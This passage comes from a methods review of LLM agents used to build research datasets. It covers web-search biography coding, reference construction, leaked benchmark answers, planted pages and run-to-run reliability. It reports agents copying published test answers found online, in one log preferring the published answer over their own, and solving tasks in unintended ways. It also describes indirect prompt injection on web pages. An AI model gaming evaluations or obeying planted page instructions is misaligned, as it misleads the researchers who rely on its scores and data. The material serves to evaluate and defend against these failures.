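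The case for tools is stronger in programming. Without tools, the annotators did worse than chance because they tended to prefer GPT-4's faulty solutions to the correct ones in the original dataset. Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on how the code looks, which seems to have removed this preference.

Other tasks showed no benefit. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the versions with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools beat all of them. On easy programming tasks, where annotators based on GPT-4-type models already scored above 97%, adding the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the code interpreter caused the drop. On general chat, where the tools were not meant to help, the loss was at most about two points. The researchers inspected 30 of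 the failures there and found an unsuitable tool in nine. For example, the system sometimes fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and picked the more accurate one, when the correct choice was the one that refused.

Findeis and colleagues had dropped their less prescriptive early prototypes as unreliable, and a later comparison is consistent with that decision. When they gave GPT-4o just a search tool and a code interpreter, accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four datasets. With the detailed prompt, the model often replied in a format that the software could not read. Current models are far better at using tools, so these results are weak evidence about how many steps a researcher should prescribe today. But access to a tool still does not guarantee a benefit, and a comparison with a good prompt and no tools is easy to run.

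Three people also judged the 100 factual pairs. When they did not call a tie, they chose the better answer 77% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the best version with tools. If human choices had been the reference, some of the system's correct judgements would have been scored as errors. If its mistakes were unrelated to the human ones, it would have matched human labels on only 0.77 × 0.81 + 0.23 × 0.19, or about 67%, of the pairs.

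These scores do not measure the system's vulnerability to false web pages. An LLM alone judges the search results, and nothing checks whether the pages are true, so an erroneous or planted page could turn a correct judgment into a wrong one.

### Biographies from the open web

The annotator uses search only to supplement a text that the researcher has supplied, whereas the system that Zhu and colleagues built to collect data on political careers gets all its evidence from search. They ran three experiments to test reading, searching and condensing separately.

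The first experiment tested reading. The researchers took 197 Chinese officials from a database that research assistants had coded by hand, which held over 4,000 career entries for this sample. They gave LLMs each official's full profile from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia and the assistants' main source. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.109 higher on F1 than the human coding, and the leading models recovered 10 to 16 percentage points more of the verified career events. The second condition holds here because person and model work from the same page, but for that reason the result does not measure how well the system would do if it had to find the page.

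In the second experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept the coder fixed and changed the evidence. They sampled 198 American politicians and 200 ministerial officials from 36 OECD countries. The coder received the person's Wikipedia page, a report from an agent that could search the whole web, or a report from an agent that could not open Wikipedia.

The third experiment tested condensing. The researchers took the pages that an agent had retrieved and gave them to the coder in two forms. One was the full text of every page, typically about 300,000 tokens in all. The other consisted only of the passages that the agent had selected while searching, about 30,000 tokens. The table shows the results of both experiments in percentage points relative to coding the Wikipedia page:

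| Evidence given to the coder | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from agent with full web access | +31.4 | −5.2 | +14.7 |
| Report from agent without Wikipedia | +24.3 | −4.1 | +11.7 |
| Selected passages only | +17.2 | −0.9 | +10.4 |
| Full text of all retrieved pages | +8.8 | −2.8 | +4.5 |

Most of the agent's advantage came from positions missing from Wikipedia, such as early jobs, minor concurrent roles and work outside politics. The loss in precision was small by comparison, but it matters for some research questions. A few invented or misattributed banking jobs would distort a study of whether ministers ever worked in banking more than they would a study of average career length.

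The comparison is with Wikipedia, not with trained researchers who search the web. Volunteers write Wikipedia biographies for general readers and have no reason to list every post a person has held. The 31-point gain is good evidence that Wikipedia pages give an incomplete record of careers, but it does not show that the agent searches as well as a research assistant would.

Giving the coder selected passages instead of the full text of the same pages roughly doubled the gain in recall. Recall also fell as the coder's input grew longer. Selecting a passage lost information in the HellaSwag case, but the amount of text there was very different. When an agent has collected 300,000 tokens and most are irrelevant, the coder overlooks things, and selection helps. Selection helps less with a short document that the model can read in full, and the selected passage may still omit something. Models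 have become better at using long inputs, so the difference between full text and selected passages may be smaller today.

### A reference made from the systems' own findings

No existing dataset lists the full careers of the American and OECD officials, so Zhu and colleagues had to build their own reference. They call it the consolidated ground truth, and for each official they made it in four steps:

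1. They collected nine biographies. Four came from agents (two models, each with and without Wikipedia), four came from LLMs that coded the Wikipedia page, and one was a human-written biography based on Wikipedia.
2. They split the biographies into single claims, such as one post with its dates, and standardised names and dates so that they could match claims.
3. A claim that appeared in at least five of the nine biographies entered the reference automatically.
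4. GPT-5-mini judged every other claim using the material that the agents had archived. It rated the support from 1 to 5, and claims rated above 3 entered the reference.

Five of the nine biographies come from the same Wikipedia page. If that page has a wrong date and all five repeat it, the date enters the reference unchecked, and an agent that found the right one loses points. A post that only the agents found can appear in four biographies at most, so it always goes to the judge. But the judge's evidence is the agents' own archive, so if the archive contains a page about someone else with the same name, the judge may find strong support for a false claim.

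To check the judge, two research assistants reviewed claims about a sample of 20 OECD officials. They could search the web and did not know the judge's verdicts. Their verdicts matched the judge's on 91.3% of the claims on average, which suggests that most of its decisions were sound. But the assistants reviewed only claims that at least one system had made, so this check cannot reveal posts missing from all nine biographies.

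Recall measured against such a reference is therefore relative to what the compared systems found. If the reference contains no false claims,

true recall = measured recall × (true posts in the pool / all true posts),

where the pool is everything that at least one system found. Suppose an official held 40 posts and the nine biographies together contain 30 of them. The agent found 28 and the Wikipedia coder found 20:

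| | Posts found | Measured recall (out of 30) | True recall (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 28 | 93% | 70% |
| Wikipedia coder | 20 | 67% | 50% |

The agent finds 1.4 times as many posts by either measure, so the ranking is reliable. However, its lead is 27 points in measured recall but only 20 points in true recall, and the 93% greatly overstates how complete the data are. The published results fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 0.82 to 0.85 for the agents and F1 scores mostly between 0.87 and 0.89, which would put recall at roughly 0.9 or higher. Recall that high is easier to reach when the agents have supplied much of the list they are scored against.

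A system outside the pool has the opposite problem. If it finds 30 true posts and five of them are missing from the reference, its measured precision is 25 out of 30, or 83%, although it has made no mistakes. In the third experiment, the researchers left the biographies coded from full pages and selected passages out of the pool so that they would not influence the reference. A true post that only the full-text coder noticed would therefore count as an error. The judge also relied on what the agents had archived, so the reference may favour the selected passages over the full pages, which could explain some of the difference between their results.

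A better pool would include a search that does not depend on the agents. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* compared the agent with a person who searched without AI tools for five scholars, and with a person who used an AI chat assistant for five others. The study pooled the agent's and the person's findings, and human reviewers checked each one against its source. The sample is very small, but the design can reveal profiles that the agent missed, and it does not rely on an LLM to judge what is true.

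Two independent searches also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If one search finds n₁ true posts, another finds n₂, and m posts are in both, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the agent finds 28 posts, a person finds 20 and 14 are in both lists, the estimated total is 40, of which the two lists together contain 34. The formula assumes that the second searcher is no more likely to find a post the first one found than any other post. In practice, both will find the prominent posts and miss the obscure ones, so the estimate is best treated as a lower limit. If they had 18 posts in common, it would be only 31, however many obscure posts remained undiscovered.

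### Rules for evidence and records of gaps

Afonso and colleagues focus on making the agent choose sources consistently. Before the run, they fix a protocol with an evidence policy that ranks types of source, for instance a constitution above a statute and a statute above official guidance. The policy also sets rules for conflicts between sources, which may require the agent to prefer the more authoritative or more recent source, report both values, or refer the case to a person. In the Verel example, the model itself chose an annual report over a press release. With an evidence policy, the researchers would have made that choice in advance for every official.

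Every value must come with a word-for-word quote, either a link with an access date or a document name with a page number, and the exact place in the source, such as an article or table row. This makes an invented source easier to catch, but only if someone checks the references.

When the agent cannot fill a cell, it leaves a note, called a gap record, that includes the reason. The reason might be that the search found nothing, the question does not apply to the unit, the definition is unclear, or a conflict between sources is unresolved. An ordinary blank cell could mean any of these things, or that nobody looked. Filled cells carry a status showing whether the agent found the value directly, inferred it, or based it on a substitute measure.

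A gap record shows that a search failed, but the fact may still be easy to find. *CroissantMiner* also tested a ReAct agent, and in 15 of 30 sampled errors the agent had left a field empty although the documentation contained the answer. In eight of these 15, the agent had reported the relevant information, either in another field or in its explanation for leaving the field empty. A researcher who reads such explanations can recover some values without a new search.

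Afonso and colleagues tried their method on a 2025 update of the Global Tax Expenditures Database, which records tax breaks and the revenue governments forgo through them. The agent ran on gpt-5.5 and covered eight countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, at a cost equivalent to about $21. It filled all 181 cells on legal and institutional matters, such as how often a government reports on its tax breaks. Of the 48 cells for the amount of revenue forgone, six per country, it filled only 16.

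Afonso and colleagues attribute the difference to one of their own rules. To keep the figures comparable, all estimates for a country should normally come from the same report and the same year. Many official reports give separate figures for value-added tax and income tax but combine the smaller taxes. The agent could have taken the missing figures from other reports, but it followed the rule and recorded gaps. A protocol ought to work this way, because the researcher can see what data the rule leaves out and may decide to relax it. The rule does not explain every gap, though. For some countries, the agent found no usable source at all, and without an independent search, we can't tell whether one exists.

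The 181 filled cells measure coverage, not accuracy. The method includes a verification stage where a separate agent rereads the cited sources to judge whether they support the values, but the researchers did not run it or compare the values with the published database or human coding. Complete coverage may mean that these countries document their tax rules well, or that the agent answers even when the evidence is weak. The second possibility is hard to rule out for categorical questions, because an agent that finds nothing can often choose "no" or "none" instead of recording a gap.

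The run produced 136 evidence records for 197 filled cells, so either some records support several cells or some cells have no record.

One published record illustrates what a quote can and cannot establish. The Argentine report gave no total in pesos for value-added tax, so the agent added two rows of the table:

10,632,064.4 + 1,311,227.6 = 11,943,292.0 million pesos.

Both numbers appear in the quote, and the agent recorded that it had added them. Someone who knows how the report defines its categories still has to judge whether the sum is the right measure under the codebook.

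### How to score blanks and rows

Systems that may answer "not found" need two accuracy figures, and *DataParasite Enables Scalable and Repurposable Online Data Curation* (Sun, 2026) reports both. The system runs a separate web search for each person or organisation on a list. For 100 computer scientists, it looked up where and when they received their doctorates and where they first held a tenure-track job. Sun calculated accuracy once with every "not found" counted as wrong and once with those cases excluded. For example, if an agent answered for 80 people out of 100 and was right about 76 of them, the two figures would be 76% and 95%. The higher figure covers only the people the agent could find, and an agent can raise it by answering "not found" more often.

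Accuracy was perfect in Sun's other two tasks, which concerned the deaths of 100 Nobel laureates and the first elections of current US senators. Both groups are unusually well documented, so the result is a poor guide to accuracy on deputy ministers. To check whether the model had simply remembered the facts, Sun ran it again without web search. It correctly stated whether a laureate was alive in only 44% of cases, and it answered "not found" to every question about a date of death or a senator. This does not settle the question, because a random sample of laureates very probably includes some whose dates of death any LLM knows. The model may therefore have been unwilling, rather than unable, to answer from memory.

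Other recent evaluations have agents build whole tables, sometimes including the list of rows. In *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), twenty systems had to compile complete lists from the web in Korean, and their average F1 for rows was about 0.36. This looks much worse than the results for biographies partly because the standard is stricter. A row counts only if its name and every other cell are correct. If each of five cells is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 59% of rows (0.9^5) are fully correct, even before counting the rows the agent missed. The test dates from June 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

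*Web2BigTable* (2026) uses a related benchmark, WideSearch, in which a task succeeds only if the whole table matches. At the same 90% accuracy per cell, a table of ten rows and five columns would pass about once in 200 attempts. The benchmark reports both the average and the best of four runs. Researchers building a new dataset should look at the average, because without reference labels they can't tell which run is best. They should also check how each paper defines its metrics, since "Item F1" measures whether the right rows are present in *Ko-WideSearch* but whether individual cells are correct in *Web2BigTable*.

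Scores by row and column can help locate a problem. If an agent has confused two people, most of one row will be wrong, while a misunderstood codebook definition is more likely to spoil one column. An average over all cells would not distinguish these two errors. *SODIUM* (2026), a benchmark in which six search agents fill a database one cell at a time, reports both row and column scores.

### Uneven documentation between countries

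An agent can only find published material that a search engine returns. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) queried three search engines and four language models with web search on 1,901 news events in nine countries, varying the language of the question and the user's location. The language models generally drew on a less diverse set of news sources. For local users, 41.3% of the news the search engines returned was domestic, and the share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the language models. For tourists, emigrants and foreign users, there was no consistent pattern.

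Kerche and colleagues studied which sources the models used. An international source can be as accurate as a local one, but a local newspaper may be the only outlet that reported a minor official's appointment. The results also mean that the language of the queries and the apparent location of the computer must stay the same between validation and the full run.

Documentation affects the later stages too. In the biography experiments, recall tended to be lower when more of the evidence was in languages other than English. Kerche and colleagues cite a test by Liu and colleagues in which models' question-answering accuracy was about four percentage points lower when the news articles had not been translated into English.

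The number of pages an agent reads is a poor measure of how much it has covered. In each of Zhu and colleagues' three samples, the agent read an average of between 21 and 23 pages per official, but the kinds of pages differed. Government sites and journalism made up 78% of the pages for Chinese officials but only about 41% for Americans, for whom the agent relied more on reference databases and advocacy groups. An evidence policy that ranks government sites first would therefore have different effects in the two countries.

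They argue that agents help most where existing biographies are thin. Their supplementary test on Chinese officials supports this. Baidu Baike already covers these careers thoroughly, and the agent raised recall by only 3.8 points. The comparison within the main experiment does not support it, although they say it does. F1 rose slightly less for officials outside the United States (14.3 points) than for American officials (15.1 points). None of the samples comes from a country with very poor documentation, where an agent would be most useful and most likely to fail.

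A pooled reference can hide such failures. Suppose the compared systems together find 90% of all posts in one country and 50% in another. An agent with a measured recall of 90% in both has a true recall of 81% in the first and 45% in the second. If ministers in both countries have held ten posts on average, those in the first would appear nearly twice as experienced, and this error would carry over into any regression using the variable.

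When many research assistants collect data, some of their individual habits cancel out, but Afonso and colleagues point out that a model's preferences affect every unit in the same direction. In their run, international organisations and governments supplied most of the sources in every country, and the specialised economic press was almost absent. This is reasonable for tax data but would be a serious omission in a field where the press reports changes first. They recommend publishing the mix of source types and comparing the share of gaps across regions and languages. Crabtree, Gonzalez-Rostani and Kim, in *Failing Faster, Learning Better*, similarly advise researchers to log sources and check whether errors cluster in cases that matter for the research question.

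Another option is to let people correct the search while it runs. *LLM-Based Web Data Collection for Research Dataset Creation* (Berkane, Charpignon and Majumder, 2025) describes a system that lets users inspect and change its decisions and includes measures against search-engine bias. A researcher who knows a country's press can add the right newspaper or a local spelling of a name. But if the researcher improves the search only for familiar countries, the gap between well and poorly documented units may grow, and a validation score from the familiar countries will not apply to the others. To measure the gap, someone with the necessary language skills has to search independently for a few units in each country, including those for which the agent reported finding nothing.

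## Leaked answers and planted pages on the open web

Independent searches are expensive, so a researcher may prefer to score an agent against a published dataset. The agent may then find that dataset online, or a page that repeats its values, and copy the answer. This leakage breaks the fifth condition, that the system cannot reach the reference labels. The score will then overstate the agent's accuracy on the remaining units, because nobody has yet published those values for it to copy.

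A page can contain the right value without being a leak. Suppose the published dataset lists Tomas Verel as deputy minister from 2014 to 2018. An agent that takes these dates from his ministry CV has done the task properly, even if the human coders used the same CV, because the ministry probably has CVs for its other officials too. If the agent instead takes them from a spreadsheet in the dataset's online archive, that is a leak, because the spreadsheet covers only officials someone has already coded.

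### Copied and remembered answers

A model may also know the answers from its training data. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from search results that contain clues derived from the test itself. A dataset that appears after a model's training ends cannot be in its training data, but, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out, an agent with internet access can still find it.

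Memorised answers and answers copied from the web need different checks. Running the agent without web access, as Sun did with the Nobel laureates, reveals some of what it has memorised but not what it would copy. Blocking a page stops the agent from copying it, though the agent can still give a memorised answer.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) avoids most of the memory problem with 335 questions about facts published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every agent tested got fewer than 2% right. With search, their scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of web research. Some of that gap may come from harder questions, but the results suggest that agents often use search to confirm what they already know. If so, a validation score based on famous people would overstate a pipeline's accuracy on a dataset of mostly obscure ones.

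### How often agents find the answers

Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on public AI tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. They checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the question from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for answers in the pages agents opened during medical benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the results of a similar review for BrowseComp.

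| Test | Agent | Questions on which it found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Three Perplexity agents | 3.4% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | Tongyi DeepResearch | 24% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exams) | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.7% |
| MedQA, first 100 questions | Gemini Deep Research | 60% |
| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6, several agents together | 0.9% |

These rates limit how far leakage can raise a score. If a share λ of the validation units leaks, and the system would have been right on a share a of those units anyway, the score can rise by at most

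λ × (1 − a).

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, a leakage rate of 3.4% would change the score on the whole test by only about half a point. Gemini found far more answers, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so it had little room to improve. MedQA has been public since 2021, and the model may have memorized it.

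Wang and colleagues report that leakage can raise scores by up to 4%, but they did not rerun the questions with the sources blocked. Tongyi DeepResearch correctly answered 24.8% of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 20.8% of the 77 for which no search result pointed to a site that often hosts test material. The four-point gap matches the reported figure, but those 77 questions may have been harder. The agent found the actual answer online for only three of the 149 questions, so these finds cannot have added more than two points to its score.

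The effect is easier to see within a run. On MedMCQA, the share of correct interim answers rose from 19% on the turn when the agent opened a page with the answer to 79% on the next turn. Part of the jump is artificial, because turns without an interim answer counted as wrong. In one log that Han and colleagues print, the agent compared its result with the published answer and chose the latter.

None of these studies examined a social science dataset. Such a dataset will usually have fewer copies online than a popular medical exam, but a query with an official's name and post closely resembles a row in the dataset. If an agent that is normally right 70% of the time finds and copies the published value for half of the validation units, it will score 85%.

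### Later pages in tasks about the past

Some variables describe what people knew or expected at a certain time, such as how likely a coup seemed in 2012. A page from 2013 that reports the coup reveals the outcome, even if nobody has published the dataset. For a plain fact such as a start date, later pages cause no problem and may be more reliable.

Researchers often try to exclude later pages with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known, they searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each question opened. At least one returned page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, according to an LLM judge that was fairly reliable on such pages.

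Later information leaked through old pages that publishers had updated, old articles that linked to recent news, and pages that gave a wrong date. An omission could also reveal the answer. A timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which settled the question of whether one would start by 2024. Leaks become more common as questions age. About 47% of the pages returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with about 27% for questions from 2025.

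To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had an LLM forecast the outcomes of 93 questions for which Google had returned a revealing page. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that revealed or strongly hinted at the answer. Because all 93 questions had leaks, the difference between these scores doesn't estimate the average effect over all questions.

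Removing every page with later information would still not be enough to prevent leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "wuhan" among articles from before the COVID-19 pandemic. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only later. The ranking seemed to reflect later events, even if the pages themselves were old.

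The model's memory is another source of hindsight, and *OracleProto* (2026) warns that a published training cutoff does not guarantee that the model lacks later information. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes estimating the effect by comparing a model's errors on questions resolved before and after its cutoff, adjusted for difficulty. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead splits the model's stated reasons into separate claims, checks when each became known, and has the model rewrite its answer if any claim became known too late. This method misses any later knowledge that the model uses but does not state.

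### What the remedies cost

The safest protection against copying is to have coders label a fresh sample and keep the labels unpublished until scoring ends. The test stays realistic because the agent can search the live web exactly as it will for the remaining units. However, the labelling costs money, and other researchers have to wait for the labels. The label file must also be inaccessible to the agent. CAISI discovered that agents had found the solution to one of its tests in an accessible configuration file. Fresh labels do not help with later pages, because the outcomes are public anyway.

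Blocking domains takes little effort but doesn't stop every leak. Wang and colleagues found medical answers on exam-preparation sites and forums as well as on sites that host datasets. Curated sources can leak answers too. The agent Valyu, which seems to draw on sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no MedQA answers but found 78% of the answers to a test built from PubMed articles. That is a leak if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but a researcher collecting findings from articles would want the agent to find those answers.

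A block can also remove legitimate evidence. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores fell on two of three tests. The agents may have lost copies of the answers, useful pages, or both. A researcher who blocks a site during validation has to keep it blocked for the full run, or the procedure being validated will differ from the one that labels the remaining units.

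An archived collection of pages gives much firmer control and makes the test repeatable. However, it is smaller and probably tidier than the live web, which makes the search easier. It also may not remove hindsight. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system that returned only archived pages but ranked them using live Google results, so present-day relevance still influenced what the model read.

Log inspection does not change the search. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had a model review every transcript, checked the flagged ones by hand and counted confirmed cases as wrong. An improved check later found three more cases. CAISI also combined an LLM with human review and warns that its tool may miss cases. It found many attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways but confirmed only a few that succeeded, such as three by GPT-5 on a set of 40 hacking challenges. Many commercial research tools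 show only a summary and a list of links, so users cannot inspect the full search.

Counting every flagged answer as wrong can overcorrect. Anthropic flagged 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on BrowseComp, blocked the leaks and reran the questions. Eight of the 11 were still right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. Anthropic also reran the questions behind 11 flagged answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only five were still right. Rerunning the affected units is therefore worth the small amount of extra work.

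### Pages written to mislead

Planted pages can put wrong values into the dataset itself, whereas leaked answers only inflate the score. Some planted pages contain instructions for the model, often hidden from human readers. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can work because the model receives the researcher's instructions and the page as one continuous text, with no reliable boundary between them. Other planted pages simply make false claims.

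Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for hidden or visible instructions to AI systems. They confirmed such instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. The true number is higher, because they looked for known phrases and could miss disguised or non-English instructions. They also cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

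For most datasets, the risk from randomly scattered instructions is tiny. An agent that opened 25 random pages for each of 600 units would encounter 0.12 of them on average. But the affected pages were concentrated on 285 hosts, and some topics, such as job listings and shopping, had higher rates. Many of the instructions are meant to protect content or identify bots, while about a tenth of the wider collection is meant to manipulate someone's reputation. On a single site, 540 pages carry instructions for models to treat the page as the authority on its subject and to trust no other source.

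*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to otherwise real search results. On average, pages containing misinformation were the most likely to have their intended harmful effect, and pages with injected instructions were less effective than most. The added page had this effect in 90.5% of runs with GPT-4.1-mini in a fixed search workflow, but in only 4.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model could choose its own searches. These rates measure susceptibility, not how often such failures happen in practice, because *SafeSearch* kept only test cases that had already fooled a weaker model.

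More searching helped only when the researchers required it. When GPT-4.1-mini could stop searching early, it failed in about 74% of runs, whether the limit was three searches or nine. When it had to use all nine, the failure rate fell to 37%. Adding a warning about unreliable pages to the prompt did little, while using a separate model to filter the search results cut failures by roughly half.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built an artificial web of 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. They then put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although many truthful articles were available. It made about as many tool calls as before (6.6 on average, up from 6.5), and models generally remained confident in their wrong answers. In a small comparison group, people's accuracy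 fell only from 98% to 93%.

A planted page can lower accuracy even if everything on it is true, so fact-checking the page would not reveal the problem. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added documents that correctly answered a slightly different question, as a page with the dates of Verel's predecessor might. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3.

Placing a false page on the real web can be easy. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own site about his supposed talent for eating hot dogs. According to Futurism, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claims within 24 hours, while Claude was not fooled. There were probably few other pages on the subject, as is the case for many deputy ministers. Newer models than those in the experiments will probably compare sources better, but they can only do so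 when there is more than one source.

### Why a random sample says little about targeted units

Suppose planted pages affect 0.5% of the units in a dataset. The chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them is

(1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 0.37.

The researcher would need to sample about 600 units to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected unit. If a sample of 200 contains none, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 300 units in a dataset of 20,000.

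Targeted errors tend to fall where someone has a motive, so they can distort a dataset even when the overall error rate is low. Suppose 200 of 20,000 officials have a corruption conviction, and planted pages lead the agent to record a clean history for 100 of them. Overall accuracy drops by half a percentage point, but the dataset loses half the convictions. A random sample of 200 officials would contain about two with convictions. If the agent missed one, the researcher would have little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake.

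The rate of errors caused by planted pages can also change after validation, because it depends on other people's decisions. For ordinary coding errors, it is reasonable to expect the same system to make about as many next month as it did in the sample. But if a dataset becomes an annual index that investors or voters use, the people it covers gain a reason to influence it, and a first-year score cannot measure the effect of pages they publish in the second year. A larger sample would make the first-year estimate more precise, but it would not show how the rate changes later.

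### Hostile text in single-pass labelling

Single-pass labelling is also exposed to hostile text. A tweet or product review can contain instructions to an AI system, which the model reads with the rest of the text. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on a single-pass task, summarising one page per call. Closed commercial models followed the page's instructions in 0.6% of runs. Small open models did so in 8% of runs when the page came as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows an instruction was hidden. Researchers who convert documents to plain text before labelling them take the same risk.

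Planted text is a bigger problem when the model searches the web. In single-pass labelling, the researcher has the complete collection before the first call and can scan it for suspicious instructions. Nobody can add to it afterwards, and if the model labels each text separately, a hostile text can affect only its own label. An agent may open a page that did not exist when the project began, and one false page about a ministry can affect the data on every official who worked there. Such a page can also change what the agent searches for next and when it stops, and may even lead an agent with access to other tools to take harmful actions.

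False claims matter less in single-pass labelling because the label usually describes the text. If a news item reports an invented protest, "reports a protest" is still the correct label. But an agent that records whether the protest took place gets the value wrong if it believes the item. A human coder who searches the web may believe it too, and the agent's wrong value then counts as correct because it matches the coder's.

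## Repeatability, and whether units are labelled separately

Even with no leaked answers or planted pages, running the same pipeline twice can produce two different datasets. The agent might find the port authority's annual report on Monday and record that Tomas Verel started there in 2009, then find the press release first on Tuesday and record 2010. The third condition for trusting a validation score is that the procedure the researcher scores must also label the remaining units. The researcher therefore needs to know whether such differences come from chance variation within the same procedure or from a change in the procedure.

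### Why two runs differ

An LLM usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) still saw results change from run to run in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. One cause is rounding, because the last digits of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can vary with the load on the provider's servers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in those digits can change which one is chosen.

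In single-pass annotation this matters little, and Reiter and colleagues got nearly the same labels when they repeated an identical run. In an agentic pipeline, a differently worded first query can bring up different pages, and every later search builds on them. Other differences come from outside the model:

| Source of variation | Example | Do two runs on the same day reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
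| Random token choice | The first query names the ministry in one run but not in the other | Yes |
| Early choices | Opening the newspaper profile first sends the run after the shipping executive | Yes |
| Tool failures | The ministry's site is down, so the agent never reads the CV | Only if failures are frequent |
| Changing search results | New articles push the annual report off the first page | Rarely |
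| Model updates | The provider changes the model between the pilot and the full run | No |

The third condition still holds under chance variation, which affects the validation sample and the remaining units alike, so one run per unit gives a fair estimate of accuracy. Drift, a lasting change in the model or in the search results, breaks the condition. Suppose a pilot finds 90% accuracy, and halfway through the full run an update lowers it to 80%. The finished dataset will be 85% accurate. If the agent works through the countries in alphabetical order, all the extra errors fall on the second half of the alphabet, which is differential error. Processing the units in random order would spread the extra errors out.

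Karjus warns that providers may update or withdraw a model, which sometimes changes how an otherwise unchanged workflow performs. When the model is used as a measuring instrument, he advises keeping its version, the prompts, the outputs and the evaluation material. Running an open-weight model locally prevents silent updates, but web content still changes. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat evidence of reliability as expiring when the model, the document collection or the tools change.

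To detect drift, a researcher can rerun the same units at intervals, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend for agent tests. This requires a baseline for how much the labels differ between runs on the same day. If two such runs differ on 10 of 100 units, 12 differences a month later are no evidence of drift, but 30 would be.

### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues borrow ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to define twelve measures of an agent's reliability. The measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means avoiding harmful actions such as wrong refunds. For outcome consistency, the agent attempts each task several times. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, then

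outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two systems with equal accuracy can therefore have very different scores:

| System | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Accuracy of a majority vote over five new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 1 | 80% |
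| Right in four of five runs on every task | 80% | 0.36 | about 94% |

The last column assumes yes-or-no labels and independent runs. Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first system because its failures fall on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can identify and work on. That works when someone knows the right answers. In a new dataset, nobody knows which 20% of the values are wrong, so the second, less consistent system may be the better choice. The first system repeats the same errors in every run, whereas the second system's errors show up as disagreement between runs, and a vote removes most of them at five times the cost.

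A stricter measure, pass^k, is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k runs. With k = 5, it would be 80% for the first system and about 33% for the second. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) extends this measure with reworded tasks and simulated infrastructure failures.

With few runs, the consistency score tends to be too high. If the true chance of success on a task is p and the agent makes K attempts, the expected score is

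(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p) / K.

For p = 0.8 and K = 5, this gives 0.49 instead of 0.36. Some early published scores, by contrast, are too low. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula gave zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous. The final version of the paper corrects this.

Outcome consistency also ignores which wrong answer the agent gives. An agent that dates Verel's port job to 2011 in one run and 2012 in the next scores 1 because both dates are wrong. Researchers need reference labels to apply this measure, but not to count how often two runs return the same value. They can therefore use that count on any part of the dataset, although it cannot reveal the same error in both runs.

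### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each model five times on each task. The tasks came from GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning, and from τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. GAIA is closer to data collection because the agent searches the open web.

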